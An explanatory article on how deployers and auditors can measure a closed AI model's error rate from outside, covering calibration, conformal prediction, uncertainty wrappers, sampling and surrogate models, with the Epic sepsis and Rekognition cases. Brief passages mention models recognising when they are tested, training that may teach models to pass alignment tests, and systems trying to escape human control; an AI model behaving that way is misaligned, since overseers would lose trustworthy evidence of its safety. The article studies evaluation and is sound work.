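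An insurer could treat a language model the same way, by defining the job as sorting its own customers' letters, deciding how many errors it can tolerate, and checking random samples for as long as it uses the model. A wrong label costs a policyholder money regardless of the model's activations. Google made a similar argument in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act. It said there would always be "better methods for verifying the performance of an AI system" than access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

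*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, defends black-box testing more carefully. It notes that black-box tests work for any kind of model, that AI systems are easy to query repeatedly, and that the results reflect how a system behaves in practice. The last point may no longer hold for models that recognise when they are being tested. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and does not settle when an assessor needs more.

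Whether testing outputs is enough probably depends on what the assessor wants to know. In *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, suggests that input and output data may be enough to find out whether a system has produced unlawfully discriminatory results. It notes that commenters thought assessing misuse of advanced AI might require much more access. Casper and colleagues are less satisfied with output testing even for discrimination, because a system can pass simple statistical tests and still reason in a biased way. Both views can be right, since records of past claims can show whether the insurer's model treated two groups differently but are weaker evidence about a group whose letters it has rarely processed.

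Testing in actual use is also more demanding than running a standard benchmark. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, argue that common static benchmarks may not measure what people take them to measure. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the prompt format, the settings and the surrounding software as part of what a test measures. If the insurer rewrites her prompt, she should therefore measure the error rate again. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) want continuing evaluation of this sort to be the basis of AI governance, and argue that existing American law on procurement and performance measurement already supports it. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who set up the US government's centre for AI standards and now runs an AI company, calls for public, standardised testing tools.

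The comparison with a pressure sensor is imperfect. A sensor that works at 20 and 30 degrees will almost certainly work at 25, but letters don't fall on such a scale, and adding one sentence to a letter can change its label. The insurer can still estimate the average error rate by testing a random sample of real letters. The sensor's supplier has also promised to announce design changes, but an AI vendor may not have, so the insurer needs either a similar promise or frequent checks.

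Deliberate attacks are harder to deal with. Sensors mostly wear out one at a time, but every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, and a fraudster who finds one can use it until somebody notices. Output testing is also less developed for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) judge many existing practices unsuitable for agents. If the insurer's model went on to approve claims and send payments, checking its labels would cover only the first step.

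### Why access is not yet evidence

Giving assessors more access doesn't guarantee that they will learn anything reliable. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states this objection in its title. The article, published after leading AI companies had promised outside evaluators access to their operations, discusses how to make the results useful.

*Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), recommends asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Suppose a vendor says its model mislabels at most 2 per cent of claim letters and, as proof, lets an assessor run a probe that distinguishes right from wrong answers to trivia questions. The assessor has had white-box access, but nobody has tested the model on claim letters. Having a clerk check the model's labels on a random sample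 of those letters would provide better evidence.

Black-box testing can be done without internal signals, but even a probe built for claim letters needs checked outputs. This is a good reason to start with outputs, though a well-tested probe might still help the engineer decide which letters to check first.

Methods for reading a model's internal states are still immature, which is a serious objection to any claim that an assessor has understood a model's reasoning and found it safe. The objection is weaker for a confidence score based on those states, because an engineer can measure how well the score predicts errors without knowing why it does.

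Outputs are not always much easier to interpret than internals. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. Nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and good results on the companies' own alignment tests may only show that training taught the models to do well on them. The insurer can check outputs more easily, because a clerk can read a letter and say what caused the damage.

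Casper and colleagues accept that access is "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit, and warn that a poor audit can be worse than none if it gives the public false confidence. Assessors also need to be independent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for assessors to keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings.

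### Four questions

Developers who want secrecy, researchers who want access and engineers who would rather test outputs disagree mainly about the following:

- **Can an outsider tie a confidence score to an error rate?** If the insurer can do this with the letters her staff already check, she has most of what she needs to decide which labels to accept.
- **Do internal states carry information about errors that outputs lack?** If they add little, secrecy costs deployers little. If they add a lot, the insurer is accepting mistakes that the vendor could have helped her catch.
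- **Can a developer share that information safely?** A signal that improves monitoring may also help a rival copy the model, and the answer may differ between a logprob, a score from a probe and a full set of activations.
- **Who decides?** At present it is usually the developer, who bears the cost of a leak but not the whole cost of a wrong label. Casper and colleagues expect developers to keep limiting access unless the law requires more.

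## Turning a vendor's confidence score into an error rate

An outsider can find out how often answers with a score of 0.95 are right by checking some of them, without seeing inside the model. The score alone doesn't show this. Suppose the insurer's vendor does supply a confidence score, and the engineer uses one week's thousand checks on a random sample of real letters.

### A thousand checked labels

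To keep the arithmetic short, let the score take only three values. The clerks find the following:

| Score | Labels | Right | Accuracy | Score minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 340 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 400 | 260 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 200 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| All | 1,000 | 690 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

The model is right on 69 per cent of the letters, but its average score is 0.79. That gives an expected calibration error of 0.10:

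ECE = 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.10

The engineer had planned to accept every label that scores at least 0.9. This rule accepts 400 labels in 1,000, so its coverage is 40 per cent. Of those 400 labels, 60 are wrong, an error rate of 15 per cent. Anyone taking the scores at face value would have expected 5 per cent. In a week with 10,000 letters, the rule would file about 600 wrongly and leave 6,000 for clerks who have time for 1,000. Lowering the cut-off to 0.7 would raise coverage to 80 per cent and the error rate to 25 per cent.

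The 15 per cent is an estimate with a standard error of √(0.15 × 0.85/400), or 1.8 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between about 11.5 and 18.5 per cent. Dobriban cites work showing that this simple interval can be inaccurate with 100 checked answers or fewer. If the clerks had checked only 100 letters, about 40 of them would have scored 0.95, and the engineer would know much less about the error rate of the labels she wants to accept.

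### Recalibration

The engineer can now correct the score herself. She replaces 0.95 with 0.85, 0.75 with 0.65, and 0.55 with 0.45, which reduces the calibration error on these thousand labels to zero. She should test the new numbers on next week's labels, because a correction table always fits the data that produced it. Real scores take many values, so the table needs more rows or becomes a fitted curve, and Dobriban warns that this may require a lot of labelled data. With less data, she may have to settle for rank-calibration, a weaker property that requires only that answers with higher scores are right more often on average.

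Correcting the scores does nothing for the ranking. The thousand labels contain 690 × 310 = 213,900 pairs of one right and one wrong label. The right label has the higher score in 113,600 pairs and the same score in 66,700, so

AUROC = (113,600 + ½ × 66,700) / 213,900 ≈ 0.69

both before and after the correction. If she leaves her cut-off at 0.9, she now accepts nothing. If she lowers it to 0.8, she accepts the same 400 labels as before, and the same 60 are wrong.

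Recalibration can still change what she should do. Suppose a wrong label costs £50 to correct and a manual check costs £5. With the vendor's score of 0.95, accepting a label has an expected cost of 0.05 × £50 = £2.50, so checking it seems wasteful. With the corrected score of 0.85, the expected cost is £7.50, so checking is cheaper. But if her managers insist on an error rate of 5 per cent, no cut-off on this score will achieve it, and she will need a score that ranks the labels better.

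### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Kim, O'Hagan and Ročková (2024), in *Adaptive Uncertainty Quantification for Generative AI*, apply it to models whose training data the user can't see. The user needs labelled examples from her own line of work but doesn't need to know how the model produces its answers.

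Suppose the engineer has n = 99 checked letters and will tolerate an error rate of α = 0.10. For each letter she computes a misfit, which is 1 minus the score the model gave to the right label. She sorts the 99 misfits from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value q. For every new letter, she keeps each label whose misfit is at most q.

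If q is 0.80, she keeps every label that scores at least 0.20. The model scored the letter about the flooded kitchen 0.786 for water, 0.175 for fire and 0.039 for theft, so the letter's set contains only "water". A vaguer letter with scores of 0.48, 0.41 and 0.11 gets the set "water or fire". She needs a score for every possible label. If the vendor returns only one label per request, she could send the letter several times and use the share of replies that give each label as that label's score.

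The guarantee is that

P(the set contains the right label) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee follows from ranking the new letter's misfit together with those of the 99 old letters. If the hundred letters come in no particular order, the new letter's misfit is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the right label whenever that rank is 90 or lower, which happens 90 times in 100 (ties can only raise this number). The guarantee holds however bad the vendor's score is, but a bad score makes the sets large and therefore less useful.

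The probability is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new letters. Once the engineer has drawn her sample of 99 letters, the true coverage of her sets will typically be within about 3 percentage points of 90 per cent. With 999, it would typically be within 1 point.

The promised error rate is also an average over easy and hard letters. The engineer might automatically accept a label when it is the only one in the set. Suppose that of 100 letters, 60 get a single label, and 9 of those labels are wrong. The other 40 get two labels, and 1 of those sets lacks the right answer. In total, 10 of the 100 sets lack the right answer, as promised, but 9 of the 60 labels she accepts are wrong, or 15 per cent. To control the error rate among accepted labels, she has to measure it directly, as she did with the 400 above.

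Calibrating separately for different kinds of letter helps with this. Conformal Tree, a method from Kim and colleagues, finds the groups automatically. It splits the calibration examples where the misfits differ most, and one additional example will very rarely change the splits. The researchers tested it on GPT-4o with two tasks: guessing a US legislator's state from two numbers that summarise the legislator's politics, and diagnosing a skin disease from patient-reported symptoms. Its sets were no larger than the ordinary method's for 78.4 per cent of test cases in the first task and 96 per cent in the second, with similar overall coverage. The sets were large where the model was likely to invent an answer. But each group needs its own examples, at least 9 for a 10 per cent error target and at least 99 for a 1 per cent target. With fewer, k is larger than n and the set has to include every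 label.

Dobriban describes a related use of the quantile rule that an engineer could easily misread. A system can refuse to answer whenever a risk score is above a cut-off, and the rule can set the cut-off so that the system refuses at most 10 per cent of the time. This does not limit how often the remaining answers are wrong.

### When last month's letters stop being a guide

The proof assumes that the new letter and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the hundred letters is equally likely. In practice, the checked letters and the live ones have to come from the same mix of customers and events, and the same model has to process both. A hard frost can break this assumption within days by filling the post with letters about burst pipes. Recalibration depends on much the same assumption but has no formal guarantee.

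The insurer can see some of these changes. She knows that there has been a frost, and can check extra letters about pipes. Since she can't see the model's training data, she should calibrate on letters that arrived after its release. She has much less protection against a change in the model itself, because the vendor may be the only one who knows about it.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems change constantly, through adjustments to the model, the software around it and the way people use it, so an accurate audit finding may become misleading "within days or weeks". They want every finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. An insurer could treat her own error rate the same way if she could tell when the model had changed.

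### Silent updates and the count to 299

Silent updates do the most damage when the required error rate is low. Suppose that the insurer wants the model to approve small payments without a clerk, and will allow this only if she is 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of seeing n correct answers in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. She needs this chance to be below 5 per cent:

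0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

She needs at least 299 cases if the plan allows no mistakes, and 473 if it allows one. The test is also hard for a good model to pass. A model with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would get through 299 cases without a mistake only about 22 per cent of the time.

Suppose the vendor replaces the model after the first 150 cases. The engineer has to restart her count from zero, because those cases are not evidence about the new model. If the vendor doesn't announce the change, she will carry on to 299 and sign off an error rate with only 149 cases from the new model. Even if all 149 answers are correct, they show only that its error rate is below about 2 per cent.

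An insurer that can check a thousand cases a week can repeat the test in a couple of days, but a small firm that can check 20 a week needs 15 weeks. If the small firm's vendor updates the model every three months, each update will arrive before the firm has finished testing the previous version.

The firm can keep a few hundred old letters and send them to the model every morning. If many labels change overnight, the vendor has probably changed the model. This check is imperfect because some labels vary by chance, and an update may leave results on the old letters unchanged while making results on new ones worse. The vendor could solve most of the problem by announcing each update, or by keeping a dated version available for a fixed period. Neither would disclose weights, activations or training methods, so the usual arguments for secrecy hardly apply.

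### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have already had to judge a vendor's score from outside. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage organs. The first version was a fairly simple statistical formula rather than a neural network. It updated each patient's score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals used it.

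*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The score's AUROC was 0.63, and its calibration was also poor. With the alert set at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18 per cent) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67 per cent). Only about 12 per cent of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

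Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap. Epic had used billing codes to decide which past patients had sepsis, and hospitals bill differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one. This is a problem for any accuracy figure that a vendor declares, even one that the law requires, because the figure may be correct but not measure what the customer wants to know.

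The model's inputs also included antibiotic use. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the score may have partly measured the doctors' own suspicion. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that researchers there came to suspect this after a later study. The insurer could have the same problem if a clerk had handwritten the cause on her old letters. A model that read those notes would score very well on the old letters and much worse on this morning's post, which has no notes yet.

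Epic disputed the findings. A spokesperson quoted by TechTarget said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, that the researchers had picked a cut-off that produces more false alarms, and that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. The study itself counted 183 flagged sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 stays flagged. Epic and the researchers disagreed on whether identifying these patients was worth the false alarms.

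The spokesperson also said that the full formula and its inputs were available to administrators at customer hospitals. If so, secrecy explains only part of what went wrong. Hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients, and that testing is needed even when the formula is published. The Michigan team measured the score's performance using only scores and patient records. To explain why the performance was so far below the advertised figure, they needed to know how Epic had defined sepsis.

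Other hospitals got different results from the same model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies and found an average AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54, hardly better than chance, to 0.72 across nine hospitals.

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company also switched to the international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can now fit the new version to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, each of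 which had fitted the model to its own data:

| Health system | AUROC | Cut-off that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version was clearly better than the old one, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. But the cut-offs still differ so much between hospitals that none could safely use another's. Emory would have to raise Michigan's cut-off from 14 to 37 to catch the same share of its cases. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

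Acting on any score can also affect the labels used to check it, a difficulty Wong and colleagues mention. An alert may lead a doctor to order tests and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis counted those orders as signs of a suspected infection. An alert could therefore help to create the label that makes it count as correct. Sepsis rates at the four systems stayed the same after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small. The insurer can avoid this problem by having her clerks judge the sample letters without seeing the model's label.

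### Rekognition and the moving threshold

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service, to compare members of Congress with a database of arrest photos. The software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested, according to the ACLU's *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. A disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour. The ACLU had left the confidence threshold at Amazon's default of 80 per cent.

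Amazon replied that the threshold was wrong for the purpose. A spokesperson told BuzzFeed that 80 per cent was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but that the company guided police to use at least 95 per cent. The next day Amazon said police should use 99 per cent. The ACLU (2018) pointed out that Amazon had set the threshold at 85 per cent a year earlier, in a blog post written with an Oregon sheriff's office on searching arrest photos. The ACLU's *Members of Congress Demand Meeting With Amazon CEO* added that Amazon's website showed 80 per cent for checking a user's identity by face.

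Amazon had a reasonable technical point, since a higher threshold produces fewer false matches. Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology* reports that the company ran a similar experiment and got very different results. But a customer could not work out from a threshold of 80, 95 or 99 per cent how many innocent people a search would pick out, because a 99 per cent threshold does not mean that 1 per cent of matches are wrong.

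The error rate depends on how the customer uses the system as well as on the threshold. Suppose that at some threshold the software wrongly matches one pair of different faces in a million. If the person in the photo isn't in the database, a search of 20,000 arrest photos will return a false match about 2 per cent of the time. With the same model and threshold, a search of ten million photos will return about ten false matches on average. A police force that wanted an error rate would have had to search its own database with photos of people whose identities it knew, and count both the false matches and the correct matches lost at the 99 per cent threshold.

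After the test, several members of Congress demanded a meeting with Amazon's chief executive, and the ACLU called for a moratorium on police use of face recognition. During the dispute, Amazon changed its advice about the same score twice in two days, so insurers and hospitals should treat a vendor's recommended cut-off as a starting point for their own measurements.

### Uncertainty wrappers

A customer can also estimate a model's error rate from the conditions in which it is working, which is useful when the vendor supplies no score or a poor one. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) notes that black-box components from other companies rule out any test that needs the model's internal state. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, proposed a workaround called an uncertainty wrapper, a separate program that attaches an error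 estimate to each of the model's outputs.

*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) explains how the wrapper works for a car that recognises road signs. Engineers first list the conditions likely to affect accuracy, such as rain or a dirty lens, and find a way to measure each one. They then collect examples in which they know whether the model was right, and fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that sorts the examples into groups with similar error rates. They calculate each group's error rate from a second set of examples that they did not use to build the tree. The wrapper also checks whether the model is working where its designers meant it to work. For instance, it uses the car's GPS position to warn when the car has left the country whose signs the model learned.

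For each group the wrapper reports an upper bound on the error rate at a chosen level of confidence. One standard way to compute the bound from k mistakes in n examples is to find the error rate u for which

P(k or fewer mistakes in n examples, if the error rate is u) = 1 − confidence level.

With k = 0 and a confidence level of 95 per cent, this becomes (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, the calculation that gave 299.

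The insurer could use the vendor's score as one of the conditions and add her own. Suppose that she divides the 400 labels with a score of 0.95 by whether the customer typed the letter or wrote it by hand:

| Letters scoring 0.95 | Checked | Wrong | Error rate | Upper bound (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 250 | 15 | 6% | 9% |
| Handwritten | 150 | 45 | 30% | 37% |
| All | 400 | 60 | 15% | 18% |

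If she accepts only the typed letters, coverage falls from 40 to 25 per cent and the error rate falls from 15 to 6 per cent. Recalibration could not achieve this, because it used only information already in the score. She would have to confirm the bounds on a fresh sample, since she chose the split after looking at these letters.

The method depends on finding conditions that predict errors. Engineers can guess that rain will cause errors in a camera system and buy a rain sensor, but it is harder to list in advance what will cause errors in a language model. If none of her conditions separates right labels from wrong ones, the wrapper will give every letter roughly the average error rate. These estimates would be accurate on average but would not help her choose between letters.

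Decision trees also produce sudden jumps in the error estimate. Gerber and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector, where moving someone from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away can put them in a different group with a very different estimate. They tried five smoother alternatives on simulated street scenes. Random forests, which average many trees, were the most promising, but all five were harder to interpret and slower to run than a single tree.

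Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, found that wrappers gave more reliable error estimates than conformal prediction for single answers, which is what the insurer needs when she accepts one label per letter. For sets of possible answers, a combination of the two methods adapted best to easy and hard cases. Wrappers have also had some industrial use. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes how the German research institute worked with IAV, an automotive engineering company, to fit one to an existing AI component.

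*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) shows how such a bound can fail. The study wrapped four small neural networks that identify types of white blood cell. It used blood from 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 measured particles per donor. Data from 33 donors trained the system, 33 calibrated the wrapper and 34 tested it. The wrapper used measurements of each particle and the network's answer, and set its bounds at a confidence level of 99 per cent. In most of the test samples, its range for the share of each cell type contained the true value. Samples with wide ranges also tended to be ones where the network had gone wrong. In one wide-range sample, however, the network was right and the human experts' labels were less accurate, so an error rate measured against human checks includes the checkers' mistakes.

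In another sample the network was wrong and the range was too narrow to include the true value. The researchers suspect that the calibration data were part of the cause. The 2.3 million measured particles came from only 33 people, and particles from the same person's blood resemble one another. The calculation treats every example as independent, so it can greatly overstate the amount of evidence. The insurer would make the same mistake if she checked 299 letters about a single storm, found no errors and concluded that the model was wrong on fewer than 1 per cent of all claims.

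## Estimating confidence without logits or hidden states

Recalibration, conformal prediction and uncertainty wrappers all work better when they start from a score that ranks right labels above wrong ones. The newest closed models often return no score at all, so the engineer has to make one, either from the model's text or with a second model that she can run herself. The usual methods differ a lot in cost:

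| Method | Requests to the vendor per letter | Extra work on the insurer's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | None |
| Agreement among ten labels | 10 | Counting |
| Semantic entropy of ten free-text answers | 10 | Up to 90 comparisons by a small language model |
| Open-weight surrogate | 1 | One pass through the surrogate |
| Trained proxy | 1, plus at least 1,000 once for training | One pass through the proxy, after training it |

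If one request costs 1p (an invented figure), sending each of 10,000 letters ten times instead of once adds £900 a week. At £5 per manual check, sampling covers its cost if the better ranking saves the clerks at least 180 checks a week. Sampling costs more with a model that reasons before it answers, because the customer pays for the hidden reasoning every time.

### Asking the model for a number

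The engineer can ask in her prompt how likely the label is to be right, and the model might reply "water, 90%". Researchers call this verbalised confidence. The model writes the number in the same way as any other text, so the number may not match the model's internal probabilities or the share of labels that turn out to be right. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, warn that it may reflect a learned style of communication.

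Models typically overstate their confidence. Wang and Zhang tested Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts. The model answered 26 per cent correctly, but its expected calibration error was 64 percentage points, so its average stated confidence was probably around 90 per cent.

A different prompt reduced the calibration error substantially, to 20 points. It asked for several candidate answers and "none of the above", each with a probability, and required the probabilities to add up to 1. This may have helped because the model had to compare alternatives. The insurer can easily do the same by asking for a probability for each cause on her fixed list. Of the four kinds of verbalised confidence in the study, phrases such as "I am not very sure", which were then converted to numbers, worked worst.

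Recalibration can correct overconfidence, but it won't help much if the model gives almost every label a confidence score of 95 per cent, because the scores then hardly rank the labels by how likely they are to be correct.

### Sampling several answers

The engineer can also send the same letter ten times. If the model answers "water" six times, "fire" three times and "theft" once, she accepts "water" with a score of 0.6. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/10), or about 0.15. The method needs a service that samples its answers at random. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models don't accept a temperature setting, so she can't increase the variation in their answers, but she can still count how often each answer appears.

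Counting is harder with free text, because "a pipe burst in the kitchen" and "the kitchen flooded when a pipe broke" are different strings with nearly the same meaning. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers by meaning before it counts them. A small language model reads each pair of answers and judges whether the first implies the second and the second implies the first. If both hold, the two answers go into the same group. The score is then

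SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. For ten answers that split 6, 3 and 1,

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

a nat being the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural ones. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30. A common variant weights each group by the model's probabilities for its answers, and therefore needs logprobs. The counting version needs only text.

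Two other scores do well in the benchmarks. One, called Deg, is 1 minus the average agreement between pairs of answers. In the example, the ten answers form 100 ordered pairs (including each answer with itself), and 36 + 9 + 1 = 46 of them agree, so Deg is 0.54. The other, EigV, is a soft count of distinct answers, which is 3 here. Both can also use partial agreement, so they don't require a yes-or-no judgment about whether two answers mean the same thing.

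These three scores apply to the letter, not to a particular answer, so if the engineer accepts whichever label came back first, "theft" will have the same entropy of 0.90 as "water". She should either accept the majority label or score the label she means to accept by the share of samples that agree with it.

The small model that compares the answers can also make mistakes. Methods that check whether one answer implies another did slightly better in Wang and Zhang's tests than methods that measure general similarity. Two answers can be very similar overall and still give different dates for the same burst pipe.

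### Errors the model repeats every time

Suppose a policyholder writes that the fire brigade's hoses soaked the living room. The insurer classifies this as fire damage, but the model labels it "water" in all ten samples. The samples agree perfectly and their entropy is zero, so the wrong label gets the highest possible confidence score. Increasing the number of samples to a hundred would only make the label look more certain.

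Errors like this limit how far sampling can reduce the error rate. Of the engineer's thousand checked labels, 690 were right and 310 were wrong. If the model gives the same label every time for 80 per cent of the letters it gets right and 30 per cent of those it gets wrong, 552 right labels and 93 wrong ones will have perfect agreement. Even if she accepts only these 645 labels, 14 per cent of them will be wrong. No cut-off on agreement can bring this down to the 5 per cent her managers want.

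Logprobs would be little help when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, because it also gives that answer a high probability. In *UMPIRE*, Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026) propose a score that combines sampled answers with internal signals, and acknowledge that it can't detect a wrong answer that the model repeats with high probability. A probe on the activations might catch some of these errors, but access to activations is a separate question from whether a company returns logprobs.

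*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about things that many people wrongly believe. This may be because a model that has learned a popular misconception tends to repeat it. *MedBayes-Lite* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple agreement between samples did not make a 7-billion-parameter model safe on medical exam questions, though this test was only a limited comparison.

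Rewording the question sometimes exposes an unstable answer, but in Wang and Zhang's benchmark, a method that reworded questions ranked answers no better than the best methods that repeated the original question. Asking a different model is more promising because it may not make the same mistake. Wang and Zhang cite work in which even a weaker second model provided useful information. The insurer could send each letter to two vendors' models and pass disagreements to a clerk, but would still miss the errors that both models make.

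### Borrowing probabilities from an open-weight model

A surrogate is an open-weight model used to score a closed model's answers. If the closed model labels letters, for example, an engineer can give the surrogate a letter followed by the closed model's label and read the probability it assigns to that label. This takes only one pass through the network because the surrogate doesn't have to generate any text. If the closed model answers "water" and the surrogate gives "water" a probability of 0.03, a clerk should probably look at the letter.

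The score measures how probable the answer is under the surrogate, rather than the closed model's uncertainty. A weak surrogate may assign a low probability to a correct label on a difficult letter, and a surrogate that shares the closed model's error will assign a high probability to the wrong label.

Lau and colleagues tested a surrogate model on questions about images. They sampled several answers from GPT-4o and ran them through Llava, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters. Their score combines how far apart the answers lie in Llava's activations with how improbable they are under Llava. It ranked GPT-4o's answers better than the black-box methods they compared it with did, including asking GPT-4o for its confidence.

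Measuring the effect of the substitution requires a target whose internals are readable, so the experiment used Llava itself. The AUROC was 0.876 with Llava's own activations and probabilities, and between 0.840 and 0.875 with other models' in their place. The substitution therefore preserved the ranking quite well. Calibration worsened more when the two models were very different, though a small set of labelled examples largely corrected it.

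Cui and colleagues went a step further and trained the second model to imitate the closed one. They call the method DisAAD, and it works as follows:

1. Choose 100 prompts, half from the subject area of the test and half from general conversation.
2. Send each prompt to the closed model repeatedly and keep the ten answers that agree best with one another.
3. Train a small open-weight model, the proxy, to reproduce these 1,000 answers.
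4. Train another network to tell the proxy's answers from the closed model's, and keep adjusting the proxy until that network can hardly do so.

To score a new answer, the researchers run it through the proxy and look at the logits for each token. The answer gets a low reliability score if the logits are spread over many alternatives and small overall. Logprobs don't preserve the logits' overall size, so the proxy can provide information that a vendor's logprobs would not.

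With GPT-4 as the closed model and a proxy of 3 billion parameters, the AUROCs were:

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | EigV | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| BioASQ (life sciences) | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Cui and colleagues describe this as an 18.2 per cent improvement over the best rival, but that figure is relative, and the gain in AUROC is about 11 points. Most of the gain seems to come simply from using a second model. On TruthfulQA, the same small model reached 0.78 without imitation training, which added only 3 points and made calibration slightly worse. The sampling methods also did unusually badly in these tests. Semantic entropy scored 0.58 on TriviaQA with GPT-4, whereas Wang and Zhang got between 0.71 and 0.82 on the same dataset with four other models. The models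 and the grading differed, but the proxy's lead may be smaller against stronger rivals.

An insurer should probably try an untrained surrogate first, because a trained proxy needs retraining when the vendor changes the model, and training it is a form of small-scale distillation. A tool for spotting bad labels hardly competes with GPT-4, but the insurer would want its lawyers to check whether the vendor's terms of service allow this.

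### Why a reasoning model's logprobs can mislead

Even if a vendor returns logprobs for a reasoning model's answer, they may say little about whether the answer is right. The model writes a chain of thought r before its label, and the probability of a label for a given letter is an average over all the chains it might have written:

P(label | letter) = Σᵣ P(r | letter) × P(label | letter, r).

The API would return the logarithm of the last factor, for the one chain the model happened to write.

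Suppose that 60 per cent of chains conclude that the damage came from water, and the model then writes "water" with probability 0.99. The other 40 per cent conclude that it was fire, and the model then writes "fire" with probability 0.99 and "water" with 0.01. The overall probability of "water" is

0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598.

An engineer who sends the letter once will nearly always see a probability of 0.99, whether the label is "water" or "fire". The final logprob doesn't reflect the uncertainty about which chain the model samples. To estimate that uncertainty, she has to send the letter several times and count how often each label appears, which she can do without logprobs.

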